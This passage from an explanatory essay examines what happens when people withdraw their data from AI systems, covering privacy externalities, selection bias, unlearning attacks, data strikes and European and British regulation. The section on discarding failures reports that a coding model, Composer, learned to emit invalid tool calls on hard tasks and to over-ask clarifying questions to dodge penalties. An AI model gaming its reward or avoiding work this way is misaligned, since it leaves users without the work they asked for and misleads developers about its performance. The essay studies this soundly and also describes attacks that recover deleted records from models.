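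Refusing to share data still protects facts that a system can't infer from patterns in other people's data. However many people volunteer theirs, it can't work out what a particular woman told her doctor, or the name of the friend she has fallen out with.

Economists call the same problem an externality, a cost that one person's choice imposes on others. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from users, some of whom value their privacy. Once other people's data has revealed most of what the platform wants to know about a user, she has less reason to protect the rest and will sell it cheaply.

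Suppose a woman would pay $10 to keep her illness private. If other people's data already reveals so much that refusing to share protects only $2 worth of that privacy, she will accept $3 for her data. Her data then makes it easier to guess whether the next person has the illness, so that person accepts even less. Everyone may end up selling, even if they would all have been better off had nobody sold.

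Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Under some conditions, people would be better off with no data market. This result depends on how much people value their privacy and how much good the data does, which can be a lot, as when a study persuades smokers to quit. The researchers propose that people share data through a mediator, which could help if it removed what each person's data reveals about others before passing the data on.

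### When silence looks like an admission

In the economists' model, people give up their data because withholding it achieves so little. Peppet (2011) argues in *Unraveling Privacy* that withholding it can also count against them, and gives the example of a car insurer that offered discounts of up to 25% to customers who let it monitor their driving.

Suppose four drivers cost an insurer $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year in claims. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge each of them at least the average, $700, to cover the claims. The two safest drivers accept a monitor to get a lower price. The average for the other two is now $900, so the driver who costs $800 accepts one as well. Only the $1,000 driver is left, and the insurer can infer from his refusal what the monitor would have shown, even though nobody was forced to disclose anything.

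Peppet also quotes an executive whose company was installing iris scanners in the Mexican city of Leon. The executive expected everyone to join eventually and said, "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

Privacy does not always unravel like this. More than 700 American colleges let applicants decide whether to submit their SAT scores, and a study of roughly 3,000 applicants found that many with respectable scores withheld them. Black and female applicants were more likely to do so, perhaps because they shared a view that the test was unfair. Silence also reveals little if the other side can't tell whether someone has anything to disclose. Peppet thinks these limits will do little to protect privacy overall, because sharing verified information keeps getting easier.

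The last of these limits could still help the 30-day user. An insurer that asks to see her chatbot history learns little from an empty one, because many people have never used a chatbot. That protection disappears if her account shows that she deleted something, so an operator should make a deleted history look the same as one that never existed.

### People in other people's conversations

Sometimes the operator doesn't need to infer anything, because another user supplies the information. Suppose the woman's sister asks a chatbot how to support someone newly diagnosed with diabetes, pastes in a family email and uploads a recording of a dinner conversation. The operator now has the diagnosis in the woman's own words, under an account she doesn't control. If she has never used the service, she never had a setting to change. Ireland's data-protection regulator has raised concerns about third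 parties like her.

Removing what other users have said about a woman who has left is awkward even for a willing operator. The operator would have to search other customers' private conversations for her name, and it could easily miss a message that just says "my sister". The sister who wrote that message also has a fair claim to keep her own conversation, since she was asking for help with something that affects her too.

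A limit on each user's influence during training gives less protection to someone other people write about, because it is calculated for each person typing and not for the person described. If five relatives each mention a woman's diagnosis, the simple limit on their combined effect is five times the limit for one relative.

### What one person can secure alone

The 30-day user can remove the clues she controls by deleting her chats and memories, not returning under an account the operator can link to her, and asking her family not to name her in their chats. If the operator honours her deletions, it has less data to apply its rules to. But she would have to persuade almost everyone she knows not to mention her, and she has no say over strangers whose data resembles hers.

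She also needs the operator not to make guesses about her from whatever is left. In one way this is the easiest of the five aims to meet, because the operator only has to avoid asking the model about her and doesn't need to change its weights. But outsiders can't easily check whether the operator does this, and she can't negotiate with every company that might make the same guesses. This part of the fourth aim therefore needs a rule that applies to every company, whatever its users have agreed to.

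Peppet compares three kinds of rule. A ban on asking for information often fails because people with favourable answers volunteer them. If employers may not ask women whether they plan to have children, a candidate who plans to have none can still say so, and the other candidates' silence then counts against them. A ban on volunteering information would restrict what people say about themselves, which would usually be unconstitutional in the United States. Peppet therefore prefers bans on using the information. In 2008, for example, Congress barred health insurers from using genetic information, so a customer with good test results gains nothing by sharing them.

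Such bans are paternalistic, since they stop a healthy customer from getting a discount that both she and the insurer want. That is a real drawback, but without the ban, her discount pressures everyone else to disclose. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that medicine already limits what people can consent to, because an ethics committee must approve a study before anyone sees a consent form.

A ban on using one fact also has to cover any information that can be used in its place. Peppet describes colleges that promise to ignore applicants' finances but can favour early applicants, who are less likely to need aid. Forbidding a company from guessing who is pregnant would achieve little if it could still charge more to everyone who buys unscented lotion.

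## What a system learns when people refuse or disappear

People who leave a service or opt out of training often have something in common, such as finding the product less useful than others do. The operator then evaluates and retrains its model using data from everyone else.

### Why a departure can look like an improvement

Suppose a coding assistant has 1,000 users, who each see 100 suggestions a week. Nine hundred of them accept 60% of the suggestions, and the other 100 accept 10%. Together they accept 55,000 of 100,000 suggestions, or 55%. If those 100 leave, the remaining users accept 54,000 of 90,000, or 60%. The acceptance rate rises by five percentage points, even though the model hasn't changed and people accept 1,000 fewer suggestions. Under the simplified Tab reward, the average would rise from 0.30 to 0.35.

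This could also decide which version wins an A/B test. If a new version annoys the heavy rejecters into quitting immediately while the old version keeps them, the new version will have the higher acceptance rate. An operator can avoid this mistake by borrowing intention-to-treat analysis from medicine and dividing each version's accepted suggestions by the number of people who first received it. That gives 55 accepted suggestions per person for the old version and 54 for the new one.

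Statisticians classify missing data by its cause. If a fault wipes a random tenth of the logs, the data is missing completely at random, and the remaining logs are less precise but not misleading. Despite the name, data is "missing at random" when the chance of a gap depends only on things the operator has recorded. For example, if the fault mostly affects people with an old version of the app, the operator can give more weight to the old-version logs that survived. Data is missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on the missing information itself, as when people skip rating a film because they disliked it.

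Deleting the records of people who leave can prevent the operator from correcting for their absence. While the operator still has the old logs of the 100 people who left, it can see that they were heavy rejecters and adjust for that. Once it deletes those logs at their request, it may no longer know what sort of people are missing.

### Retraining on the people who stay

A misleading acceptance rate does more harm when the operator retrains on the same incomplete data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this process in rounds. In each round people use the current model, some of them quit, and the operator trains the next model on those who remain and on newcomers. For each group of users:

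users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the model makes more mistakes for that group. In the researchers' simulation, this share was one minus the group's error rate. Two groups began with 1,000 users each and gained 1,000 newcomers per round. A single classifier could serve both groups well, and at first it did. Then, by chance, one group had slightly less data, so training favoured the other, and more people in the group with less data quit. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from that group.

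A group that the model serves badly can end up supplying little of the data, even if newcomers keep arriving. Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 new users per round. If the model is wrong half the time for one group, half its users quit each round and the group settles at 2,000. If the model is wrong 1% of the time for the other, that group grows to 100,000. The badly served group then supplies about 2% of the data.

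Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text-completion systems built from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions. Crowd workers retyped tweets with one of the systems, rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used 1,000 responses to simulate how the user base would change. They compared ordinary training with a method that gives extra weight to the cases a model handles worst. For African-American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, while results for Standard American English were slightly worse.

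The researchers chose which tweets each worker typed, so the workers were not necessarily using their own dialect. Also, people who say they would quit may not do so. The method doesn't require the operator to know who belongs to which group, but it can only give extra weight to cases still in the data.

An opt-out from training could have the same effect without anyone leaving. If most people who use an unusual programming language turn training off, the assistant may keep improving for everyone but them. They might still think the privacy is worth it, but people who write in a common language can opt out and lose almost nothing.

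### Correcting for missing people

Recommender systems have a similar problem because people usually watch and rate films they like. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) built a complete table of film ratings and revealed about 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to appear. They then compared the error from predicting five stars for films that people would have given one star with the error from predicting five stars for films they would have given four. Across the full table, the first error was about four times as large as the second. Measured only on the visible ratings, it was about one-fifteenth as large, because few one-star ratings were visible.

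Their remedy is to weight each record by 1 divided by the chance of observing it. Suppose 80 of the 100 heavy rejecters leave and 20 stay. The plain average for the remaining 920 users is 58.9%. Each heavy rejecter had a 20% chance of staying, so each of the 20 counts as 1/0.2 = 5 people:

(900 × 60% + 20 × 5 × 10%) / 1,000 = 55%

This is the original average. On a set of real song ratings, the same kind of weighting cut the predictions' mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989.

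Those chances are hard to work out. For the songs, Schnabel and colleagues estimated them from a small sample of ratings that people gave to songs picked at random. In a test with coat shoppers, they used facts about the coats and about the shoppers, such as age and location. An operator could survey a random sample of its current users, but it can't make people who have left answer. To know that only one heavy rejecter in five stayed, it also needs to know how many left.

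If all 100 leave, weighting can't help because nobody remains to represent them. Even if 20 stay, they may differ from the 80 who left, perhaps because their employer requires them to use the product. Weighting also makes each of the 20 count five times as much in training, which weakens their privacy and makes the model change more if they leave too.

Before deleting the 80 people's logs, the operator could record that 80 heavy rejecters left that month, but not who they were. That total would be enough for the calculation above and would reveal little about any one person, provided the groups were large.

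### How discarding failures can reward them

Operators also leave events out of training for technical reasons. Composer's developers found that this can change how a model behaves. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Because Composer never received a negative reward for invalid calls, it learned to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail.

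Suppose a proper attempt at a hard task earns +1 if it works and −1 if it fails, and it works 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If examples with broken calls are discarded, they leave the weights unchanged, just as a reward of 0 would, so a broken call does better on average than a proper attempt. Training then encourages broken calls indirectly. It makes failed attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, other actions become more likely, including broken calls. The developers fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

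Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers wanted it to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped it from asking too often. Without a change, it would have edited less and less. The developers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

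If a model can influence whether an event happens, and would probably be penalized for it otherwise, dropping the event from training can reward the model for causing it. A withdrawal might meet both conditions, unlike a random server fault. Suppose an operator removes all of a person's recent conversations from training when she opts out. If people tend to opt out after bad conversations, the operator loses some of the clearest evidence of its model's failures.

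Training is more likely to do too little to discourage whatever made a person leave than to teach an assistant to drive people away. Removing a person's conversations also removes the good ones, and people leave rarely, often after weeks of use and for many different reasons. Composer, by contrast, could produce a broken call instantly and on many tasks.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with reward hacking (earning rewards without doing what its developers wanted). In their view, each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". That works only if dissatisfied users stay long enough to complain and the operator keeps their complaints.

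An operator could penalise the model for departures, as it does for broken calls, but it would then be training on the withdrawal itself, which may not be permissible. It can also learn from departures by monitoring them, as Composer's developers did with the rate of edits. It could count how many people leave under each version and hold back one that drives more of them away. Departures would still influence the product, but only as a total.

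### When withdrawing draws attention

A refusal can make a person easier to single out. Suppose one browser in 50 sends websites a request not to track its user. A site that has already narrowed a visitor down to 100 possible browsers could use that request to cut that number to about two.

CNIL sees a similar danger in filters that block answers about a list of people who have objected. If a chatbot answers questions about everyone in an office except one person, her colleagues may guess that she objected. CNIL therefore prefers general rules that apply to everyone, whether or not they objected, such as detecting and replacing personal details whenever the product isn't meant to supply them. If a company has to use a list, CNIL wants it to keep the list secure and check how much the filter helps others identify the people listed.

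Deleting a person's data from a model can also expose that person. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tested an attacker who can query a model before and after a deletion but can't see its weights. The attacker submits a person's record to both versions and compares how confident the two answers are. The attacker learns what a deletion looks like by first training imitation models and deleting records from them.

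For a simple model trained on income data, the attacker could tell whether a record had been deleted or never used with 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. An attack on the original model alone did no better than guessing. The person whose record was deleted would have been better hidden if she had never asked for deletion. This matters most when simply being in the data reveals something private, as with a model trained on patients who have a certain disease.

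The attack did not always work. It scored only 51% on a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits. In another test, deleting ten records at once out of 5,000 cut its score from 97% to 84%, because each deletion made the others somewhat harder to detect. Chen and colleagues also found that using differential privacy and publishing the model's answer without its confidence each reduced the attack almost to guessing.

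An attacker who has the weights may be able to recover the deleted record itself. The earlier example of a model that averages ten users' numbers shows how. The average was 6 before one user left and 5 afterwards, so her number was 10 × 6 − 9 × 5 = 15. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, extended this idea to linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted facts about a person:

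C × (old weights − new weights) = a × deleted record

- C describes how the facts in the training data vary together. The attacker can estimate it from public data about similar people.
- a is a single unknown number. The attacker can work it out because these models usually include an entry that equals 1 for everyone.

On US census data about income, the attack recovered deleted records almost perfectly. The researchers had retrained each model from scratch, so better unlearning would not have helped. The attack works by comparing the old model, which is still available, with the new one, which leaves out the person's data as they asked.

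The attack also requires both sets of weights and works best on simple models that differ by one person's data. A commercial chatbot usually keeps its weights private and changes for many reasons at once, so its users face much less risk. The risk is greater when a company publishes a small model and then a corrected version. Bertran and colleagues recommend protections such as differential privacy.

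People who never asked for deletion can also lose some privacy. Chen and colleagues found a small effect on the privacy of records that stayed in the model. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports a stronger attack on such records, which also compares the model from before and after deletion.

### When leaving together changes a system

People have long used withdrawal as a protest. *Why Facebook users’ “strikes” don’t work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) mentions a 2009 strike by users of the Spanish social network Tuenti over its terms of service, and a 2015 revolt on Reddit in support of a dismissed employee.

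*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated protests of this kind against a film recommender. In a boycott, people delete their data and stop using the service. In a data strike, they delete their data but keep using the service as guests, so they receive recommendations based on each film's average rating. The researchers retrained the recommender without the protesters' ratings, then measured the share of films people liked that it would have ranked at the top of their lists.

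With everyone's data, the recommender found 77.4% of those films. When 30% of users boycotted it, the figure fell to 53.9%. Nearly all of this drop came from counting the boycotters as zero, since 70% of 77.4% is 54.2%. Without the boycotters' data, recommendations for the remaining users got only slightly worse.

A strike by 30% of users lowered the figure only slightly, to 76.7%. But recommendations with no personalisation would have scored just 1.4 points below the full system, so the strike removed about half the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the recommender's performance to that of a method from 1999. Vincent and colleagues argue that such small differences can be worth a lot to a company, because personalised recommendations greatly increase how much people watch.

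Strikes did less damage to a recommender with 20 times as many ratings:

| Benefit of personalisation lost in a 30% strike | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All users, including strikers | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users not on strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

With the larger dataset, the strike mostly hurt the strikers, who had given up their own personalised recommendations. Other people's ratings contained much the same patterns, so losing the strikers' ratings had little effect on the recommender. This overlap also makes a strike hard to organise on a large service, because so many people would have to join. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* put 30% of Netflix's users at about 55 million people.

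A smaller group can have more effect if its tastes are unusual. When half of the horror fans went on strike in the simulation, recommendations became 0.24% worse for the other horror fans and 0.03% worse for everyone else. This gives a group some power over the part of a service it knows best, but recommendations worsen most for the people most like the strikers. The pattern did not always hold, as a strike by half of the artists slightly improved recommendations for the rest.

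These simulations assume that the company deletes the strikers' old data and retrains without it. If a chatbot company's opt-out covers only new conversations, a strike would not make its current model worse. A strike would affect a system like Tab sooner, because Tab depends on fresh responses. But Tab handles so many requests that it could lose a great many users before it had too few responses to learn from.

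People can also put pressure on a company by giving their data to its competitor. In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht call this "conscious data contribution". It may improve the competitor's product, but it would not help people who wanted to keep their data private.

A group can have much more influence by changing its data than by withholding it. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied freelancers who agree to put the same unusual mark in their résumés, so that a platform's model learns to connect the mark with a skill. In the researchers' worst case, and with an ideal classifier, the share of people who need to take part is at most:

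ξ / (1 − S + ξ)

Here S is the success rate the group wants, and ξ (xi) is how often the mark already appears in other people's data. If one résumé in 1,000 already has the mark, the group needs only about 1% of users for 90% success. If one in ten has it, the group may need half of all users.

In experiments with almost 30,000 résumés, a group could influence the model with nearly perfect success by altering fewer than 100, if it could also change the skill labels the model learned from. If it could change only the text, it needed to alter a few hundred. Hardt and colleagues think one person acting alone is largely powerless to change such a model in a lasting way.

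A few people can teach the model what a rare mark means because few other examples contain it. People who withdraw remove examples of patterns that others usually keep supplying. But the freelancers' method works only if they keep giving the platform their data, so it doesn't help someone who wants to stop.

Later work suggests that coordination has its own problems. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that when several groups act at once, the outcome depends on their sizes and how well their aims agree. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action under differential privacy, which should make a group's task harder because it limits how much each member can influence the model. The paper also cites research on free-riding, in which people share the benefits of work they leave to others.

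A group is therefore most likely to change a system by leaving when its members supply something that few others do and the operator stops using their old data as well as their new data. Even then, the operator may misread the change. When the 100 heavy rejecters leave the coding assistant, its acceptance rate rises, so a company that watches only that number could mistake a protest for an improvement. Protesters who want a response can reduce that risk by saying publicly how many of them have left, and why.

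## What European and British regulators require

A single user who leaves a large service has little effect on it, but in Europe and Britain she can make legal demands that the company must answer. The GDPR applies to personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person. It puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a chatbot, that is usually the company that runs it. Britain kept nearly the same rights in its own law after leaving the EU.

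### The main rights in the GDPR

Under Article 7(3), people who gave consent can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. If the 30-day user agreed to training by tapping a button when she signed up, the operator cannot make her write a letter to withdraw. Training done with her consent before she withdrew stays lawful.

Article 17 lets people have their data erased in certain situations. A company has to erase data that it no longer needs or that it used unlawfully. It also has to erase data after someone successfully objects to its use, or withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. The exceptions include data that the company needs in a lawsuit. CNIL gives the example of a person who points out that a company holds sensitive data about her without legal justification. A month of ordinary conversations with an assistant could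 easily contain sensitive data, even if the operator never sought it.

Article 21 lets a person object when a company uses her data on the basis of its own interests or the public's, rather than her consent. Her reasons must relate to her particular situation, and the company must stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for a legal claim. She can object to direct marketing without giving a reason, and the company cannot refuse.

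Some companies cannot tell whose data they hold. Article 11 does not require them to keep extra information just to find out, and a company that can show it cannot identify someone can turn down her request. She can renew the request by supplying the missing information. CNIL suggests a username or a picture, and says the company may ask for proof that the data is hers only if it has reasonable doubts. The company may use what she sends only to handle her request, which also limits what it can learn from a refusal.

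This could help with the Gemini chats that Google disconnects from users' accounts before reviewers read them. A user who had kept a copy of her chat could quote it so that Google could search for it, but few people keep copies of the chats they most want to delete.

### What a person loses under legitimate interest

A company that relies on legitimate interest can use personal data without asking first. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains when this is lawful. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), finalised in November, set three conditions:

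1. The company or someone else has an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. The company needs the data, because no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The person's interests and rights do not outweigh the company's interest.

The company has to check all three before it starts, and keep a record of its reasoning. The EDPB also warns companies against defaulting to legitimate interest because it looks less restrictive than the alternatives.

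A company that turns training on by default cannot easily rely on consent, because silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent under the GDPR. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that AI providers often rely on legitimate interest for training, although its use for this purpose has been legally disputed. The choice changes what a user can do:

| | Company relies on consent | Company relies on legitimate interest |
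|---|---|---|
| If she does nothing | It may not train on her data | It may train on her data |
| To stop the training | She withdraws, without giving a reason | She objects, and gives reasons from her own situation |
| The company's response | It has to stop | It can refuse if it proves compelling grounds |
| Training already done | Stays lawful if her consent was valid | Stays lawful if the company met the three conditions |

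Having to give reasons is a particular problem for someone who wants to keep something private. The 30-day user's best reason for objecting is that her chats mention her illness, so she may have to tell the operator's privacy team about it to stop the operator from training on those chats.

Refusing her should be difficult, though. Under the 2024 draft of the guidelines, a company must prove that its grounds are essential, according to *New rigorous but practical EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for consultation*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The interest that first justified using the data is not enough, nor is showing that the data would be useful. *Latest updates on legitimate interest* (2024), from the legal blog EU Law Analysis, says the GDPR moved the burden of proof onto the company. An operator that defends its old model by saying that one user has little effect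 on it can hardly argue that her next month of chats is essential.

Most of the large chatbot companies also let people turn off training without giving a reason, so many users will never have to make this argument. But each company decides what its settings cover. A user who wants to stop a use of their data that the settings don't cover may still have to object, as people did through Meta's form, which asked them to explain why.

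Objecting can also be slow. CNIL says a company normally has a month to respond and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. An assistant updated every five hours would have 432 new versions in 90 days. Article 18 lets a person ask the company to stop using her data, though not to delete it, while it considers her objection. When a system is updated this often, the pause could protect her more than the eventual decision.

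People also have to know that a company has their data before they can object. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), published for consultation in July, a company that collects training data from websites may not have to inform each person if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The draft suggests that companies exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping. CNIL encourages tools that would let people object before a company collects anything, such as a list of people whose data it should not gather. That seems the best approach for people who have never used the service, since they won't see its settings page.

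The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, a few days before Meta planned to begin. It found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest as a basis for the training, partly because Meta had told users about its plans and they could object or make their posts private.

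The Cologne judges ruled in urgent proceedings, after only a preliminary examination, and the case concerned posts that were already public. The ruling is therefore weak support for training on private conversations with an assistant. But under its reasoning, offering an opt-out also strengthens a company's legal case for using people's data without asking them first.

### When a trained model contains personal data

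These rights clearly apply to logs and training datasets. Regulators had no common position on whether the rights also applied to a trained model, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the EDPB in September 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. National regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

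Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to get personal data about those in the training set out of it, either deliberately or through ordinary questions that bring it out by accident. A regulator has to consider all the methods that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This test is demanding for a model that has undergone unlearning, because ordinary compression or further training can bring back material that was supposedly removed. If people are likely to compress the model, testing only the uncompressed version would not be enough.

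Under the opinion, the 30-day user's illness has a different status from her rejected suggestions. If the model can output her illness because it was trained on her chats, it contains her personal data, and she can exercise her rights over the model as well as the logs. Under Article 7(3), her withdrawal does not affect the lawfulness of earlier training, but an operator that still runs such a model is still using her data.

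Her rejections only made some suggestions slightly rarer for everyone, and nobody could infer a fact about her from that change. The GDPR protects people from the use of information about them, but it does not give them a general right to have a model become what it would have been without them, which is the third aim of withdrawal.

The EDPB also considered what happens when a company trains its model unlawfully, for example by ignoring valid objections. If the model still contains personal data and the same company runs it, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. If another company runs it, they look at whether that company properly checked things such as where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach. The checks should be more thorough when the model poses greater risks.

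If the company made the model truly anonymous after the unlawful training, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it, as long as this involves no personal data. So a company could break the law by training on someone's chats and keep using what it learned from them. Regulators can act against the original breach, but a person who objected to any use of their chats may feel the company has kept the main benefit.

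### What CNIL expects of companies

CNIL's January 2026 guidance turns the EDPB's opinion into practical advice. CNIL wants a company to tell anyone who makes a request whether it is treating the request as one about the training data, the model or both. Otherwise, a company might delete a user's chats and let the user assume that it had also changed the model.

The company then has to find out whether the model has retained anything about her. CNIL recommends testing it with carefully chosen questions. A developer that trained its model on web pages may ask the person for prompts that she thinks would reveal her data, such as part of an online biography for the model to complete. A public figure with an encyclopedia entry could do this easily, but the 30-day user would need to remember roughly how she described her illness, and she may have deleted the chat.

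If a company finds a person's data in its model, it has to confirm this to them, and if they asked for a copy, it should show them examples of the model's answers. If the company's tests find nothing but cannot rule out that the model memorised some of their data, CNIL recommends telling them that it may have.

CNIL considers retraining the most effective way to remove or correct data. A company that still has its training data can delete hers and retrain the model. CNIL allows companies to collect requests and retrain periodically instead of retraining for each person. If the next training run will come after the deadline for answering her, the company can filter the model's answers in the meantime. After retraining, it should give the new version to its customers, if necessary with a contract that lets them use only a regularly updated model. It should also encourage anyone with an older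 copy to delete or replace it.

CNIL treats filters as a second choice, for when retraining would be disproportionate, and the company has to show that people cannot get around them. CNIL would rather companies avoid the problem by anonymising their training data or, if they cannot, making sure the finished model is anonymous.

Whether a company has to act depends on how sensitive the data is, how much harm its disclosure could do, and how great a burden a remedy would be. CNIL considers the money, computing and staff a remedy would require, and its environmental impact. It also considers harm from false statements in a model's output, such as that someone committed a crime or that a living person is dead.

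Two of CNIL's examples show how it would weigh these factors. In one, a large language model trained on many public sources correctly describes the official roles of public figures, and one of these figures asks the company to erase her data. Retraining would be very expensive, so the company can in principle refuse. In the other, an insurance model was trained on real claims, and its developer did not make it anonymous because that would have made it less accurate. A claimant discovers that certain questions reveal details of his financial settlement. The company must in principle offer him a solution, even though he had not objected beforehand to being in the training data.

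The 30-day user's illness is much closer to the settlement than to a politician's job, because it is private, its disclosure could harm her, and the public has no particular need to know it. But a filter could meet CNIL's requirement in the insurance case without a new model, and a filter would not help someone who wants the company to stop holding the information.

Under CNIL's approach, whether the cost of retraining is disproportionate depends heavily on whether a company considers requests one at a time or together. If retraining costs $5 million, doing it for one person seems disproportionate in almost any case. But if 10,000 people make requests over three months and the company retrains once for all of them, the cost is $500 per person. A company that considers each request separately could therefore refuse all 10,000, even though retraining once for the whole group would have been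 reasonable.

CNIL also warns companies that its position is based on current technology, and that they may later have to grant requests they can refuse now if methods for finding and removing a person's data improve. Someone whose request is refused may therefore have good reason to repeat it a few years later. Companies that plan to limit people's rights must say so when they first explain how they will use the data, much as medical researchers tell patients before a trial that their results will stay in it if they withdraw.

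### Whether erasure requires retraining

Many companies would rather not retrain their models at all. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, defends that position in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. The article recommends that companies delete a person's data everywhere they store it and keep it out of all future training, including feedback loops, but leave existing models as they are.

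Kota argues mainly that a company can guarantee this exclusion and an auditor can check it, whereas nobody can yet reliably verify that unlearning has worked. Research on unlearning supports the point about verification, since the same weights can arise with or without a person's data. Kota adds that one person's influence is spread over billions of weights, so retraining would do little for that person's privacy.

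The argument holds only if the original training was lawful, the request comes from one person, and tests show that the model does not memorise or leak data. If any of these conditions is not met, Kota accepts that the company may need to retrain at its next planned update. No regulator has yet tested the argument in an enforcement case.

With those conditions, Kota disagrees with CNIL less than the title suggests. CNIL also accepts that retraining is sometimes too much to ask, and its insurance model would fail Kota's third condition because it reveals a claimant's settlement. But CNIL starts with a person's rights, which extend to any model that contains her data, and the company has to justify doing less than retraining. Kota starts with the company's data stores and considers the model only if something has gone wrong.

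Critics can attack each condition. A test may miss a leak because it used the wrong questions, and the EDPB's standard covers every method that people are reasonably likely to use. A company could meet the second condition however many people asked, by counting each person's request separately. The conditions also leave unanswered Pistilli and Trevelin's objection that a person has not really taken back her consent while the model keeps what it learned from her.

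Excluding a person from future training works well if the company builds its next model from scratch, because the new model never learns from her data. But in a continually learning system like Composer, every later version would build on the 30-day user's first month, even if the operator excluded her data from day 30 onward. CNIL's periodic retraining would not help either if the company only continued training the same model.

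An operator could solve this by occasionally restarting from a base model that had never learned from users and training it only on data from people who had not withdrawn. The old responses would be less useful for this training, but the restart would remove her direct influence by a definite date, which the operator could tell her when she left.

Kota's position is reasonable for her rejected suggestions, provided the operator describes it honestly. It is not enough for information about her illness if the model can repeat it.

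### What companies have promised British and Irish regulators

British and Irish regulators have recently obtained promises from companies about how they will handle personal data. In October 2026, ten AI developers told Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that they had made or would make data protection changes (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). The developers were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

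The ICO wants developers that train on personal data to identify a lawful basis, explain clearly what they do, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The ten companies' commitments range from clearer information to better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. A British user therefore cannot assume that all ten have promised the same thing, or that any of them will remove her data from an existing model. The ICO says it is monitoring their progress.

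The ICO also pointed to growing evidence that people can extract training data, including email signatures and passwords, from models. This weakens any general claim that trained models are anonymous. The ICO has opened formal investigations into X and xAI over how they handle personal data in relation to Grok, and over Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos.

The Irish regulator has more influence over the big AI companies than other regulators do because many of them have their European headquarters in Ireland. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how its supervisors work with companies voluntarily, outside formal inquiries, and try to change products before they launch in Europe. Acting early suits AI training because a promise not to train on someone's data protects them more if it is made before training.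 But the public learns little about what companies agreed to.

AI agents can now connect to a person's email and direct messages, and several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or other personalised tools took from those messages. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) describes such training as a serious intrusion on users and non-users, and says it does not comply with the GDPR. After talks with the DPC, the companies gave clear commitments not to do it.

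This protects people whom no opt-out setting could protect. If the 30-day user's sister connects an agent to her own email, the agent may read everything the family has written about the illness. The user may never know, so she cannot object. Under these commitments, the companies will not train on those emails, whatever the sister's settings. It is less clear whether the commitments apply if the sister copies one of the emails into an ordinary chat, since the DPC's statement concerns messages that companies obtain through agents and similar tools.

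The DPC was more cautious about health data and other sensitive information. It told companies that they may not train on such data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several have committed not to use it, but talks continue. The DPC did not name the companies in either case. It also reminded people of their "right to opt-out of AI model training", a phrase that makes the right sound simpler than Article 21 does.

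### The EU's proposed rules on AI training

The EU may soon change these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would add an Article 88c to the GDPR on using personal data to develop and run AI. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the article would recognise this use as a potential legitimate interest, but companies would still have to show that they needed the data and that people's rights did not outweigh their interest. People would also get an unconditional right to object, which the industry statement by EAIF (2026) describes in similar terms.

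The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first opposed the new article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that they wanted to drop it. But the negotiating position that they agreed on 21 October, Council document 14756/26, includes a version of it, now called Article 88bis. The accounts of that version suggest the following comparison:

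| | Current law | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
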